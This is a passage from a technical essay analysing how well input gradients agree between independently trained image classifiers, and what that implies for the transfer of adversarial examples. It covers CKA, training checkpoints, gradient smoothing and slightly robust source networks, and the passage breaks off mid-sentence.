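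Another approach avoids matching units altogether. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and others proposed in 2019, asks whether the two networks agree about which images are similar to each other. To compute its linear version:

1. Put the activations of one layer for $N$ images into a matrix $X$, with one row per image and one column per unit. Do the same for the other network to get $Y$.
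2. Subtract the average from each column.
3. Compute $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. Each is an $N \times N$ table of inner products between images.
4. Treat the two tables as long lists of numbers and take their cosine:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(L^2)}}$$

CKA lies between 0 and 1. If each layer has a single unit, it is the squared correlation between the two units' activations. The layers can have different widths because both tables are $N \times N$. Rotating or permuting the units doesn't change CKA, because replacing $X$ with $XQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation or permutation matrix, gives $XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$. Rescaling the units unevenly does change it. Klabunde and colleagues report Kornblith's argument that a measure should not ignore every invertible linear map, because when a layer has more units than there are images, any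 two full-rank sets of activations would then count as equivalent.

Two layers with unrelated activations can still have a CKA above zero. If each has an effective dimension of $d$, the formula above gives about $d/(d+N)$ for $N$ images. With $d$ = 100, that is 0.5 for 100 images and 0.09 for 1,000. Some estimators correct for this, so a CKA score means little unless we know the estimator and the number of images.

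We can also apply CKA to gradients by stacking the hidden gradients of $N$ images as rows. A high score then means that images with similar gradients in one network also have similar gradients in the other, but not that the same perturbation harms both. If one network's input gradients were the other's, all rotated by the same 90 degrees, the CKA would be 1 and the cosine at every image could be 0. In *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients*, Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020) built a similarity index from both activations and gradients, noting that earlier work had largely ignored gradients. They report state-of-the-art results in comparing networks trained independently on different datasets.

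### Layer similarity and transfer in a 2025 study

Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, applied CKA to the activations of 20 convolutional networks from torchvision, a public library of image models. For each pair of networks, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other. The scores had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest was 0.32, between VGG-11 with batch normalisation and DenseNet-201, and the highest was 0.57, between two small networks designed for mobile devices. Similarity fell as the difference in the number of layers grew, and DenseNets scored low with every other architecture.

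Individual pairs of layers varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.99. Similarity was highest in the first layers, lower in the middle and slightly higher again at the end. Klause and Bunzel attribute this to the early layers all detecting edges and textures and the final layers all classifying. I am cautious about the start of the curve because the highest-scoring "layer" was DataParallel, which they describe as the first layer of every network. In PyTorch, DataParallel is a wrapper around the whole network, so its output is the final class scores. If they recorded the output of every module, part of the high similarity at the first position comes from the last layer. The pattern also may not hold for other training data, since the X-ray networks that Neyshabur and colleagues trained from scratch had almost no similarity even at their first stage.

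Averaging over all pairs of layers also gives two identical networks a score below 1. If a three-layer network has a CKA of 0.5 between neighbouring layers and 0.2 between its first and last layers, two copies of it score (3 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2) / 9 = 0.6. Klause and Bunzel's diagonal box similarity reduces this problem. It averages only the pairs within a set number of positions of the diagonal that runs through the grid of layer pairs, from the two first layers to the two last. With a limit of one position, the two copies would score 5/7, or 0.71. Klause and Bunzel tried 19 limits from 1 to 300 and chose 5, which gave scores from 0.40 to 0.75 for their networks and showed more clearly that networks of the same family resemble each other.

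They then tested whether either score predicts transfer, using four correlation coefficients computed separately for each source network and attack. AlexNet, the VGGs and the DenseNets showed a possible relationship, but the ResNets and RegNets showed none. The diagonal score did no better on average. The apparent correlations may be noise, because transfer success often varied little. For example, success differed by only 0.07 across targets for one of the attacks with the highest correlations on AlexNet.

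A decision tree, which predicts a number by splitting the data at thresholds, did better on some attacks. Its inputs were the similarity score and the number of layers in each network. These are the results for targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class:

| Attacks | Predictions within 1 percentage point | Squared error compared with always predicting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacks | 96% | 99% lower |
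| Carlini–Wagner attacks | 91% | 98% lower |
| One-step and iterative gradient-sign attacks | 4% | 6% higher |
| All attacks | 8% | 2% higher |

The tree failed on the gradient-sign attacks, which follow the input gradient most directly. It succeeded on attacks that transferred 92% to 94% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. Similarity may also have contributed little to the tree's success. The number of layers nearly identifies each network, and the random split put pairs with the same networks in both the training and the test data, so the tree could have learned which networks are easy to fool. The attacks' success rates are puzzling because they succeeded 87% of the time on the network they were computed on, so many did better on other networks.

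I therefore take the study as evidence that independently trained ImageNet networks have moderately similar activations, and as weak evidence about transfer. We can infer little about gradients from it, because networks with similar activations can still have different gradients.

### A loss at a hidden layer, differentiated back to the pixels

The remaining approach keeps the comparison at the pixels, where both networks share coordinates, but replaces the final loss with a number computed from a hidden layer:

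1. Choose a layer in each network.
2. Define a layer loss that doesn't depend on how the units are ordered or rotated, such as the squared length of the activations, $\|h(x)\|^2$.
3. Backpropagate from that loss to the pixels in each network.
4. Take the cosine of the two pixel gradients, and repeat for other layers.

The attack of Arakelyan and colleagues pushes a layer's activations away from their starting values by maximizing $\|h(x + \delta) - h(x)\|^2$. This loss is at its minimum at the clean image, so its gradient there is zero and can't be compared between networks. For a small perturbation, the loss is about $\|J\delta\|^2$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $h$ at $x$, and the best $\delta$ of a given size points in the direction that $J$ stretches the most (its leading right singular vector). We can compare these directions between networks, but each is defined only up to its sign,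 so we have to use the absolute cosine, whose average for random directions is above zero.

We could get closer to the usual gradient cosine by using a loss that involves the labels, such as the cross-entropy of a linear classifier trained on each layer's activations. At the last hidden layer, this would nearly reproduce the usual cosine. At earlier layers, it would measure how much the networks' gradients agree when the classifier has only the features computed so far.

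I know of no published measurement of how the cosine similarity between networks' gradients varies with depth. The closest work is *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, which writes the input gradient as a product of three terms. It argues that when one of these terms differs between the source and target networks, their input gradients differ too, but it compares only the input gradients themselves.

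Two networks can have similar early layers without having aligned input gradients, so the activation results do not imply that gradients agree in the early layers and diverge later. Suppose two networks have exactly the same $J$ at some layer, but their hidden gradients $g_h$ and $g_h'$ are unrelated and have random signs. The average cosine between $J^\top g_h$ and $J^\top g_h'$ is then zero. The shared $J$ only concentrates both gradients in the same directions, which lowers the effective dimension and makes chance cosines larger in magnitude.

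### What should happen during training?

To follow agreement over training, we save checkpoints (copies of the weights) from two or more independent runs before training, at closely spaced steps early on, and then after every epoch (one pass through the training images). At each checkpoint we compute the gradient cosine on the same held-out images. We include images that either network misclassifies, because the set that both classify correctly would grow during training and the early cosines would come from the easiest images. We also recompute the null baseline at each checkpoint, since the spread of the gradients over directions changes.

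We would expect the cosine to start near zero, rise as both networks learn the strongest patterns in the data, and fall as each fits details that depend on its own run. A linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose two linear models learn by gradient descent on separate samples of the same data:

- Along one direction, both models quickly learn the same real signal, and the weight grows as $1 - e^{-t}$ with training time $t$.
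- Along 100 other directions, learning is 100 times slower. Each model starts there with random weights of total squared length 1, and ends with weights of total squared length 4 that fit noise in its own sample.

Because a linear model's input gradient is parallel to its weights, the expected cosine between the two models is about

$$\frac{(1 - e^{-t})^2}{(1 - e^{-t})^2 + e^{-0.02t} + 4(1 - e^{-0.01t})^2}$$

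| Training time | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The late fall in cosine similarity depends on training the two models on separate samples. Two linear models trained on the same images would eventually reach the same weights and a cosine of 1. Deep networks with different seeds reach different weights even with the same data, so their cosine could also fall late in training, but the linear example doesn't establish that it does.

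### Measurements at checkpoints

The closest measurement to this design is in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (BenShmuel, 2022), which started two networks from independent random weights and measured the angle between their adversarial perturbations after every training step. The perturbations began to align within the first few steps, which typically use only a small fraction of the training data, and before either network's accuracy began to improve. For a one-step L2 attack, this angle is the angle between the input gradients, so gradients can start to agree before the networks classify well.

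The neural tangent kernel likely explains this. For two images $x$ and $x'$, the kernel $\Theta(x, x')$ is the inner product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. It measures how much a training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. In very wide networks with the same architecture, $\Theta$ is nearly the same for any random initial weights. The first training steps therefore change both networks' outputs in nearly the same way, and their input gradients align once this shared change outweighs the differences from initialization.

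*What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) compares the input gradients of trained networks with gradients predicted from the neural tangent kernel. In the limit of infinite width and a tiny learning rate, this kernel stays constant during training. A closed formula then gives the network's average prediction at any time from only the kernel and the training data, so the input gradient of that prediction can be computed without training a network. The trained networks had two layers with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units, and were trained for 100,000 epochs on handwritten digits or on CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and planes, with three seeds per dataset.

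The networks' loss gradients stayed very strongly aligned with the kernel's throughout training and differed very little between seeds. Attacks computed from the kernel alone reduced the networks' accuracy about as much as white-box attacks did, eventually to 0%. If two networks' gradients each have a cosine of $c$ with the kernel's gradient, their cosine with each other is at least $2c^2 - 1$, which is 0.81 for $c$ = 0.95 but only 0.28 for $c$ = 0.8.

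These results don't describe an ordinary deep network, because Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted each network's initial output before computing its gradient, which removes the part that differs most between seeds early in training. They also chose the width and learning rate so that the kernel would barely change. In a six-layer convolutional network with ordinary settings, they found that the kernel rotated substantially at the start of training. Their networks did not show the predicted late fall in agreement, although pictures of the gradients went from coherent to noisy as training progressed. Separately trained networks can therefore share gradients that look noisy.

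Untrained networks are a poor baseline for comparing activations. The average gradient cosine should start at about zero, but activation similarity can start well above zero. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* found that two untrained networks were somewhat similar, probably because their weights came from the same distribution. The same network before and after training was much less similar than two untrained networks were.

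I know of no curve published through 2026 showing how the cosine similarity between the input gradients of ordinary, independently trained deep networks changes from initialisation to overfitting.

### Early-stopped source models

Evidence about the later stages of training comes from how well attacks transfer between networks. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and used the network from each epoch as the source of an iterative attack on ten fully trained targets. The learning rate dropped tenfold at epochs 50 and 100. For every target, the attack transferred best from a source at epochs 51 to 55 and got worse as training continued. On ImageNet, where the learning rate dropped at epochs 30 and 60, the best epochs were 31 or 35 for some targets and 62 or 67 for others. For two vision transformers, success levelled off instead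 of peaking.

Gubri and colleagues found evidence against a common explanation for why transfer declines late in training. Under this explanation, networks first learn robust features, which small perturbations can't reverse, and then fragile ones that transfer less well. They trained sources on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly fragile ones. Transfer from the fragile-feature source should have risen late in training, but transfer from both sources peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and then declined. A source trained on ordinary images also transferred best at the same epoch to targets of either kind.

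Transfer peaked just after a single learning rate drop at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125, though the peak was weaker at epoch 25. With a constant learning rate there was no peak. The sharpness of the loss, meaning how steeply it rises when the weights change, fell suddenly at each drop and then slowly increased. A lower learning rate might first remove some random variation in the weights, which would raise the cosine, and further training might then add to the run-specific part of the gradient.

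This is better evidence about gradients than most transfer results, because the targets stay fixed. Changes in the size of a target's gradients or in its distance from the decision boundary can't explain the pattern. It is still indirect, for three reasons:

- The attack takes many steps, so its success depends on the source's gradients along the whole attack path. A source with the same cosine at the clean image but a less curved loss could transfer better.
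- Rounding can corrupt the gradients of a very confident network, as we saw for cross-entropy. If the fully trained source is more confident, its attacks could get worse even though its exact gradient hasn't changed direction.
- The experiment pairs an early source with a finished target. Two networks stopped at the same epoch could agree more or less than that.

Gubri and colleagues use transfer as a proxy for how similar two networks' representations are, so their results can't test whether transfer and similarity are correlated. Measuring the cosine directly on 1,000 images, with 150 source checkpoints and ten targets, would take 160,000 input gradients, only about as much compute as three epochs of training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

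## Do gradients agree better when they are smoothed or the networks are made robust?

Averaging a network's input gradient over noisy copies of an image raises its cosine with another network's gradient. Two networks trained to be slightly robust to small perturbations also agree better than two ordinary ones. However, a robust network and an ordinary one agree no better than two ordinary ones, and their agreement falls as the robust network becomes more robust. Averaging removes only the part of the gradient that fluctuates around an image, whereas robust training also changes what the network learns.

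### Gradients that change between neighbouring images

Two losses can be nearly equal everywhere and still have very different gradients. Suppose each pixel value $x_i$ adds $x_i + 0.1\sin(50x_i + \phi_i)$ to a network's loss. The sine term never changes a pixel's contribution by more than 0.1, but the derivative is $1 + 5\cos(50x_i + \phi_i)$, which ranges from −4 to 6. Suppose a second network's loss has the same form but unrelated phases $\phi_i$. Over many pixels, the products of the two gradients' entries average 1 and the squared entries average 1 + 12.5 = 13.5, so the cosine similarity is only about 0.07 even though both losses have the same overall slope.

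Gradients of real networks change over very short distances. In Jiang and Chen's test, adding noise of one brightness level lowered the cosine between the gradients at the noisy and clean images to 0.64 for a ResNet-50 and 0.36 for a Swin-B. The ripple in the example repeats only every 32 brightness levels and would hardly change over one level, so part of the roughness in real networks is much finer.

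### Averaging over noisy copies

To smooth a gradient, we add Gaussian noise to the image $m$ times, compute the gradient at each copy, and average:

$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g(x + \xi_i), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

As $m$ grows, $G$ approaches the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average loss over a Gaussian cloud of images around $x$. In the ripple example, this leaves the slope at 1 and multiplies the ripple's derivative by $e^{-(50\sigma)^2/2}$. With $\sigma$ at one brightness level (1/255), the factor is 0.98, so the ripple barely changes. With $\sigma$ at 15 levels, it is 0.01. To remove the ripples, the noise has to be comparable in size to their width.

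Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested this on publicly available ImageNet networks. They used noise of 15 brightness levels, 10 to 1,000 copies per image, and 5,000 images that all the networks in the comparison classified correctly. One pair had VGG-13 as the source and VGG-16 as the target. The other had DenseNet-121 as the source and a VGG as the target (VGG-13 in their text, VGG-16 in their plot).

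Wu and Zhu smoothed only the source's gradient and compared it with the target's ordinary gradient. This comparison matters to an attacker, who can't change the target. For both pairs, the cosine was higher than without smoothing and kept rising as they added copies. They plot these averages on a scale that ends at about 0.2 but don't list them. Even with 1,000 copies, the angle between the gradients was therefore close to 80 degrees or more.

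Wu and Zhu split a ResNet-34's gradient into the smoothed gradient, estimated from 1,000 noisy copies of the image, and a remainder perpendicular to it. A small step along either direction made the ResNet-34 misclassify the image. A DenseNet-121 also misclassified it after a small step along the smoothed direction, but even a large step along the remainder left its prediction unchanged. Averaging therefore discards a part of the gradient that affected the ResNet-34 but had little effect on the DenseNet-121. Wu and Zhu found similar results for their other pairs of networks.

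Smoothing only one network's gradient also makes the cosine depend on which network is the source. Wu and Zhu argue that the ordinary cosine, which is symmetric, can't explain why attacks often transfer better in one direction than the other. Their five-step attack from DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, while the same attack from VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on 15.9%. Some of that gap could come from differences in how noisy the source networks' gradients are or how large the target networks' gradients are.

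### How much could averaging help?

If two networks' gradients have a cosine of 0.04, the shared part in the earlier decomposition holds 4% of each gradient's squared length and the model-specific part holds 96%, which is 24 times as much. If, as an idealisation, the model-specific part is independent from one noisy copy to the next while the shared part stays fixed, averaging the gradients over 16 copies divides the squared length of the model-specific part by 16. That leaves it 1.5 times that of the shared part. Smoothing both networks' gradients this way would raise the cosine to 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4.

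If we smooth only the source, the cosine is 0.04/√(0.04 + 0.06) = 0.13. It cannot exceed 0.2, which is also the limit for an unlimited number of source models.

Real gains are smaller mainly because much of the model-specific part of the gradient does not vary between noisy copies of the input, so averaging over the copies does not remove it. Jiang and Chen's figure of 0.64 for ResNet-50 gives a rough idea of how large this part is. If 64% of the gradient's squared length persists from copy to copy, and 4% is shared with the other network, then 60% is both persistent and model-specific.

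| Copies averaged | Both smoothed, model-specific part independent | Source only smoothed, model-specific part independent | Both smoothed, 64% of the gradient persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

With Swin-B's figure of 0.36, the limit in the last column would be 0.11. Averaging across networks doesn't have this problem, because the idiosyncratic slope differs from network to network. By this arithmetic, an attacker who can compute 16 gradients per step does better using 16 independently trained networks than using 16 noisy copies of the input on one network, though getting 16 such networks is an obstacle.

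Larger noise removes more of the model-specific part of the gradient, but the average also loses some of the shared part, which changes slightly as the noisy copies get further from the original image. On an image of 150,528 values, Gaussian noise of 15 brightness levels has the same Euclidean length as the largest perturbation that an L∞ attack limited to 15 levels can make, and the copies are visibly grainy.

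Copies with long gradients dominate the average, as source models with long gradients do in an ensemble. These are the copies that the network misclassifies or is unsure about. Scaling each gradient to length 1 before averaging would avoid this, but the average would no longer follow the gradient of the smoothed loss.

### Slightly robust source networks

Training can reduce the noise in the network itself, without adding computation at attack time. Regularisation made the gradients of the digit classifiers agree much better, but most of the evidence for larger networks concerns adversarial training. At each training step, this method searches for the perturbation of length at most ε that most increases the loss on an image, and updates the weights using the perturbed image. The budget ε controls how robust the network becomes.

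Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, used ResNet-50s that differed in this budget as source models. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class, taking 300 steps and changing each pixel by at most 16/255. The attacks were targeted, so only the chosen wrong class counted as a success. The table gives success rates for their strongest loss function, which raises the raw score of the chosen class.

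| Target network | Source with ordinary training | Source trained with ε = 0.1 | Source trained with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on images and captions) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Attack success peaked at about ε = 0.1 for every convolutional target, while the two transformers in the table were easier to fool from the more robust source. Spread evenly over an ImageNet image, a budget of 0.1 would change each value by only 0.07 of a brightness level, and the attack's own perturbations could be more than 200 times as long. The attack already blurred each gradient, randomly transformed the image at every step and accumulated momentum, so robust training helped on top of several kinds of smoothing.

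The earlier *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports a similar peak, at about ε = 1/16, with a plain iterative attack. At that ε, targeted attacks became much more effective and untargeted ones only slightly more. An untargeted attack succeeds if it pushes the image into any wrong class, so a source network that agrees only roughly with the target may already be enough.

To explain their results, Springer and colleagues propose that a slightly robust network uses features that overlap with those of every ordinary network, while a very robust one ignores the fragile features that ordinary networks depend on, so its attacks don't change those features. If so, gradient cosines with ordinary target networks should rise and then fall as the budget increases. But their evidence is about attack success, which could follow the same curve for a different reason.

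### Smoothness and similarity as separate quantities

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, a 2023 study, examines that other reason by measuring two properties of a source model separately. Gradient similarity is the ordinary gradient cosine with the target, averaged over images. Smoothness is measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, also averaged over images. A smaller eigenvalue means a smoother model. If the largest curvature is $\lambda$, a step of length ε changes the gradient by at most about $\lambda\varepsilon$, so the gradient of a source with a small $\lambda$ stays useful further from the clean image.

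The study shows why adversarial training should reduce $\lambda$. The adversarial loss is the ordinary loss plus the largest increase that a perturbation can cause. If the image sits at a local minimum of the loss, the first-order term vanishes and this increase is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\varepsilon^2$$

Training therefore penalises curvature, and more heavily for a larger budget. At most images the gradient isn't exactly zero, so the increase in loss also contains the term $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, which dominates when the budget is small. With a gradient of length 1, a curvature of 10 and a budget of 0.01, this term contributes 0.01 and the curvature only 0.0005. Adversarial training with a small budget thus mostly penalises the gradient's length.

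The study measured ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s fine-tuned on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with three seeds per setting. As the training budget grew, smoothness improved quickly and then levelled off, while the gradient cosine with ordinary targets declined gradually throughout. Transfer first improved and then deteriorated. The study attributes the rise to the early gains in smoothness and the fall to the continuing loss of similarity. On this account, closer agreement with the target's gradient is not the reason a slightly robust source transfers well, contrary to the feature explanation.

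The CIFAR-10 results against one target, an ordinary VGG-16, show how much gradient similarity and attack success can diverge. The success rates are for untargeted iterative attacks from ResNet-18s, averaged over the three seeds. The comparison assumes the cosines and success rates come from networks with the same training settings.

| How the source was trained | Gradient cosine with the target | Success, 4/255 per pixel | Success, 8/255 per pixel |
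|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.141 | 42% | 71% |
| Adversarial training, small budget | 0.139 | 50% | 83% |
| Penalty on the length of the input gradient | 0.139 | 56% | 93% |
| Penalty on the gradients of the logits | 0.185 | 66% | 91% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 0.196 | 64% | 94% |
| SAM and the penalty on logit gradients | 0.219 | 70% | 97% |

Penalising the input gradient did not change the cosine similarity, but it raised the attack's success rate by 13 percentage points with the smaller perturbation limit and 22 with the larger one. The likely cause is greater smoothness, which matters more the further the attack moves from the clean image. The penalty on logit gradients did better with the smaller limit and slightly worse with the larger one.

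SAM trains the weights so that the loss stays low throughout a small neighbourhood around them. It raised the cosine more than any other single method in the table. The study suggests, speculatively, that a SAM network behaves a little like an average over many networks. The size of the gain is consistent with this idea. If two ordinary ResNet-18s had a cosine of 0.3, averaging the gradients of three of them would raise the cosine with the VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.193, about what SAM achieved with one network.

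The Hessian eigenvalue is an imperfect measure of gradient noise because it depends on the scale of the loss. Multiplying a loss by 0.1 divides its curvature by ten, so the model counts as smoother, but its gradient direction changes between neighbouring images exactly as before. Label smoothing, which trains a network to give part of its probability to the wrong classes, may have a similar effect. It improved smoothness by this measure on both datasets, but cut the cosine with the ordinary VGG-16 from 0.141 to 0.047.

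### Cosines between robust networks

The study also varied how the VGG-16 target was trained, so some of its cosines compare two networks that had the same unusual training. Besides adversarial training and label smoothing, it used three ways of altering the training images:

- Cutout blanks out a region of each image.
- Mixup blends two images and their labels.
- CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels accordingly.

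These networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, so the networks in each pair were trained independently, whereas the fine-tuned ResNet-50s in the ImageNette experiments may share pretrained weights.

| Training method | Both networks trained this way | Only the ResNet-18 trained this way | Only the VGG-16 trained this way | Estimated cosine between shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.178 | 0.139 | 0.131 | 0.85 |
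| Cutout | 0.140 | 0.103 | 0.135 | 0.84 |
| Mixup | 0.160 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.24 |
| CutMix | 0.064 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.47 |
| Label smoothing | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.014 | 0.46 |

For comparison, the cosine between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG-16 was 0.141. It was about a quarter higher between two slightly robust networks, and slightly lower between a robust network and an ordinary one. The robust source network's training budget was only 0.01, so a small change in training had a measurable effect. Differences of 0.01 or less in the table are probably too small to interpret, since each entry is based on few networks.

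The last column adapts the earlier correction for run-specific variation to estimate how much the training method changed the direction of the shared part of the gradient. The estimate is the square root of a ratio, the product of the two mixed cosines over the product of the two matched ones (0.141 and the first column). For adversarial training, this is √(0.139 × 0.131 / (0.141 × 0.178)) = 0.85. If architecture and training method affect the shared direction independently, the effect of architecture also cancels.

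The gradients of two mixup networks agree better than those of two ordinary networks, but mixup also changes the direction they share, so a mixup source aligns poorly with an ordinary target. A small amount of adversarial training changes the shared direction much less, and the gain in reproducibility makes up for almost all of the resulting loss of alignment.

*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* proposes a general rule to explain these losses of similarity, that a source trained on a shifted version of the data agrees less with a target trained on the original data. Adversarial examples lie partly outside the distribution of natural images, and a larger budget moves them further out. Label smoothing changes only the labels, yet it reduced the cosine by two thirds, so a shift in the labels alone can be enough. The explanation that very robust networks ignore fragile features doesn't obviously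 cover this case. If a network is trained to stop at 90% confidence, for example, training doesn't keep raising its score for the correct class, so its loss may be nearly flat around each image and the small remaining gradient may be mostly noise. That would also fit the cosine of 0.022 between two networks trained with label smoothing.

The highest cosine between a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 in these experiments was 0.224, an angle of 77 degrees. The source was trained with SAM and the penalty on logit gradients, and the target with adversarial training.

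For much more robust networks, the evidence is again about transfer. Springer and colleagues attacked networks adversarially trained with a budget of 3. Attacks computed on ordinary networks were useless against them, even though the perturbations were larger than those the targets had been trained to resist. Success rose substantially as the source networks were made more robust. This would be expected if strong adversarial training, like mixup, gives networks a shared gradient direction that differs from that of ordinary networks. But robust targets' gradients also differ in size from those of ordinary targets, and success rates can't separate the effect of size from that of direction.

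## How can attacks transfer between networks whose gradients are almost orthogonal?

If the cosine between two networks' gradients is 0.02 to 0.04, a one-step attack made on one network should raise the other's loss by only 2% to 4% as much as a white-box attack of the same length. Yet in 2016 Liu and colleagues found that most adversarial examples made on one of their five ImageNet networks fooled the other four. Their perturbations were long, which explains part of the transfer.

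They measured size as the root-mean-square (RMS) change to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. The Euclidean length is √150,528 = 388 times the RMS size, so the ratio of two sizes is the same in either measure. The accuracies below are for the same 100 images as their gradient cosines.

| Perturbation | RMS size | Accuracy of the source | Accuracy of the other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative attack, small steps | 1.2–1.6 | 0% | 84–100% |
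| Iterative attack, large steps | 22.5–23.8 | 0% | 5–39% |
| One step along the source's gradient | 23.5–23.7 | 1–5% | 7–25% |
| Gaussian noise | 23.6 | no source | 67–86% |
| Gaussian noise | 36.5 | no source | 36–67% |

The networks, and therefore the gradient cosines, were the same in every row, but only the large perturbations transferred well. Direction also mattered, since a single step along another network's gradient fooled the target on 82% of images on average, while noise of the same size caused errors on 14% to 33%.

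### How long does a transferred perturbation have to be?

Suppose the target misclassifies an image once its loss has risen by an amount $A$. Under the first-order approximation, the shortest perturbation that achieves this follows the target's own gradient, and its length $r$ satisfies $r\|g_t\|_2 = A$. Setting $A$ equal to the gain from a transferred step of length $L$, which is $L\|g_t\|_2\cos(g_s, g_t)$, gives

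$$L = \frac{r}{\cos(g_s, g_t)}$$

| Gradient cosine | Required length | Share of the required rise in loss at 19$r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 25$r$ | 76% |
| 0.03 | 33$r$ | 57% |
| 0.02 | 50$r$ | 38% |
| 0.01 | 100$r$ | 19% |

The one-step perturbations had a size of about 23.5, and the small perturbations that fooled each network had a size of about 1.25, which is 19 times smaller. If 1.25 were the size of the shortest perturbation that could fool a network, the one-step attacks should have been too small to transfer between any pair of networks. But they fooled the targets on 75% to 93% of images.

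However, 1.25 is only an upper bound on the size of the shortest perturbation. Liu and colleagues set the penalty on distance to zero, so the attack's objective didn't favour short perturbations. Their optimiser, Adam, also rescales each pixel's gradient, so its first step changes nearly every pixel by the same amount, while the shortest perturbation would mostly change the pixels that affect the output most. If the shortest perturbation had size 0.47, the ratio would be 50 and a cosine of 0.02 would be enough. At 0.235, a cosine of 0.01 would be enough. These sizes are well below one brightness level, but an attack that doesn't round pixel values can produce them.

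The lengths alone therefore don't refute the first-order approximation. A comparison of two targets of the same source is harder to reconcile with it. ResNet-152 has a cosine of 0.04 with ResNet-101 and 0.01 with GoogLeNet, so an attack made on ResNet-152 should have to be four times as long, relative to the target's $r$, to fool GoogLeNet as to fool ResNet-101. But one-step attacks of the same size left the two targets with almost the same accuracy, 13% and 12%. The approximation could still hold if GoogLeNet's $r$ were about four times smaller than ResNet-101's. GoogLeNet is more sensitive to noise, but the small attacks on the two networks had almost the same size, 1.27 and 1.24.

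### Noise as a test of the first-order approximation

We can test the approximation with Gaussian noise, without a second network. A random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the target's gradient, so noise should need to be about $\sqrt{d}$ = 388 times as long as the shortest perturbation to change the target's prediction.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a more general result. Suppose the attacker is limited to perturbations in a random $m$-dimensional subspace. On average, the subspace contains a share $m/d$ of the gradient's squared length, so the loss can rise only about $\sqrt{m/d}$ times as fast within it. The shortest successful perturbation is therefore about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times $r$. Setting $m = d$ gives the worst-case attack, and $m = 1$ gives random noise. The result also holds for curved decision boundaries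 if the curvature is small enough.

Fawzi and colleagues tested this formula on four networks, with 1,000 images for each and subspaces as small as $d/100$. The measured lengths averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones. For VGG-19 on ImageNet with $m = d/100$, the shortest perturbation was 10.4 times $r$, compared with a predicted 10. The first-order approximation was therefore accurate out to about ten times $r$.

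The formula is much worse at predicting the effect of the noise that Liu and colleagues used. If $r$ were 1.25, noise would need a size of 485 to cause errors, which is more than the whole range of pixel values, so it should never cause any. But noise with a size of 36.5 caused errors on 33% of images for ResNet-152 and on 64% for GoogLeNet. For the formula to match these results, the shortest perturbations would need a size of around 36.5 / 388 = 0.09, which is 13 times smaller than the ones the attack found. GoogLeNet's 64% would also require several wrong classes to be about that close. With only one, noise could cause errors on at most half of the images, because half of all random directions lower the loss to first order.

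I wouldn't reject the approximation on this calculation alone, because nobody measured the shortest perturbations for these networks and images. But Liu and colleagues also moved one image along VGG-16's gradient and recorded whether ResNet-152 still classified it correctly. As the perturbation grew, the prediction became wrong, turned correct again twice, and ended up wrong. If every class score were linear in the pixels, the correctly classified points would form a convex set, and a straight path that left the set could not return. Their plots of the scores along the gradient direction also show that the scores aren't linear. The first-order approximation therefore fails at the perturbation sizes where attacks transfer.

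This doesn't contradict the experiments of Fawzi and colleagues, because their theorem requires a flatter boundary when the subspace is smaller. The boundary's radius of curvature must be at least $5d/m$ times the shortest distance, which is 500 times for $m = d/100$ but about 750,000 times for a single random direction on ImageNet. From a plotted cross-section of a boundary, they estimated that the condition holds down to about $m = d/1000$, which corresponds to perturbations of about 32$r$. For smaller subspaces, neither the theorem nor the test supports the approximation.

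### Curvature

Over a long step, even a slight curvature of the target's loss can matter more than the gradient. Let $h$ be the second derivative of the target's loss along the direction of the step. Including the second-order term, the loss rises by

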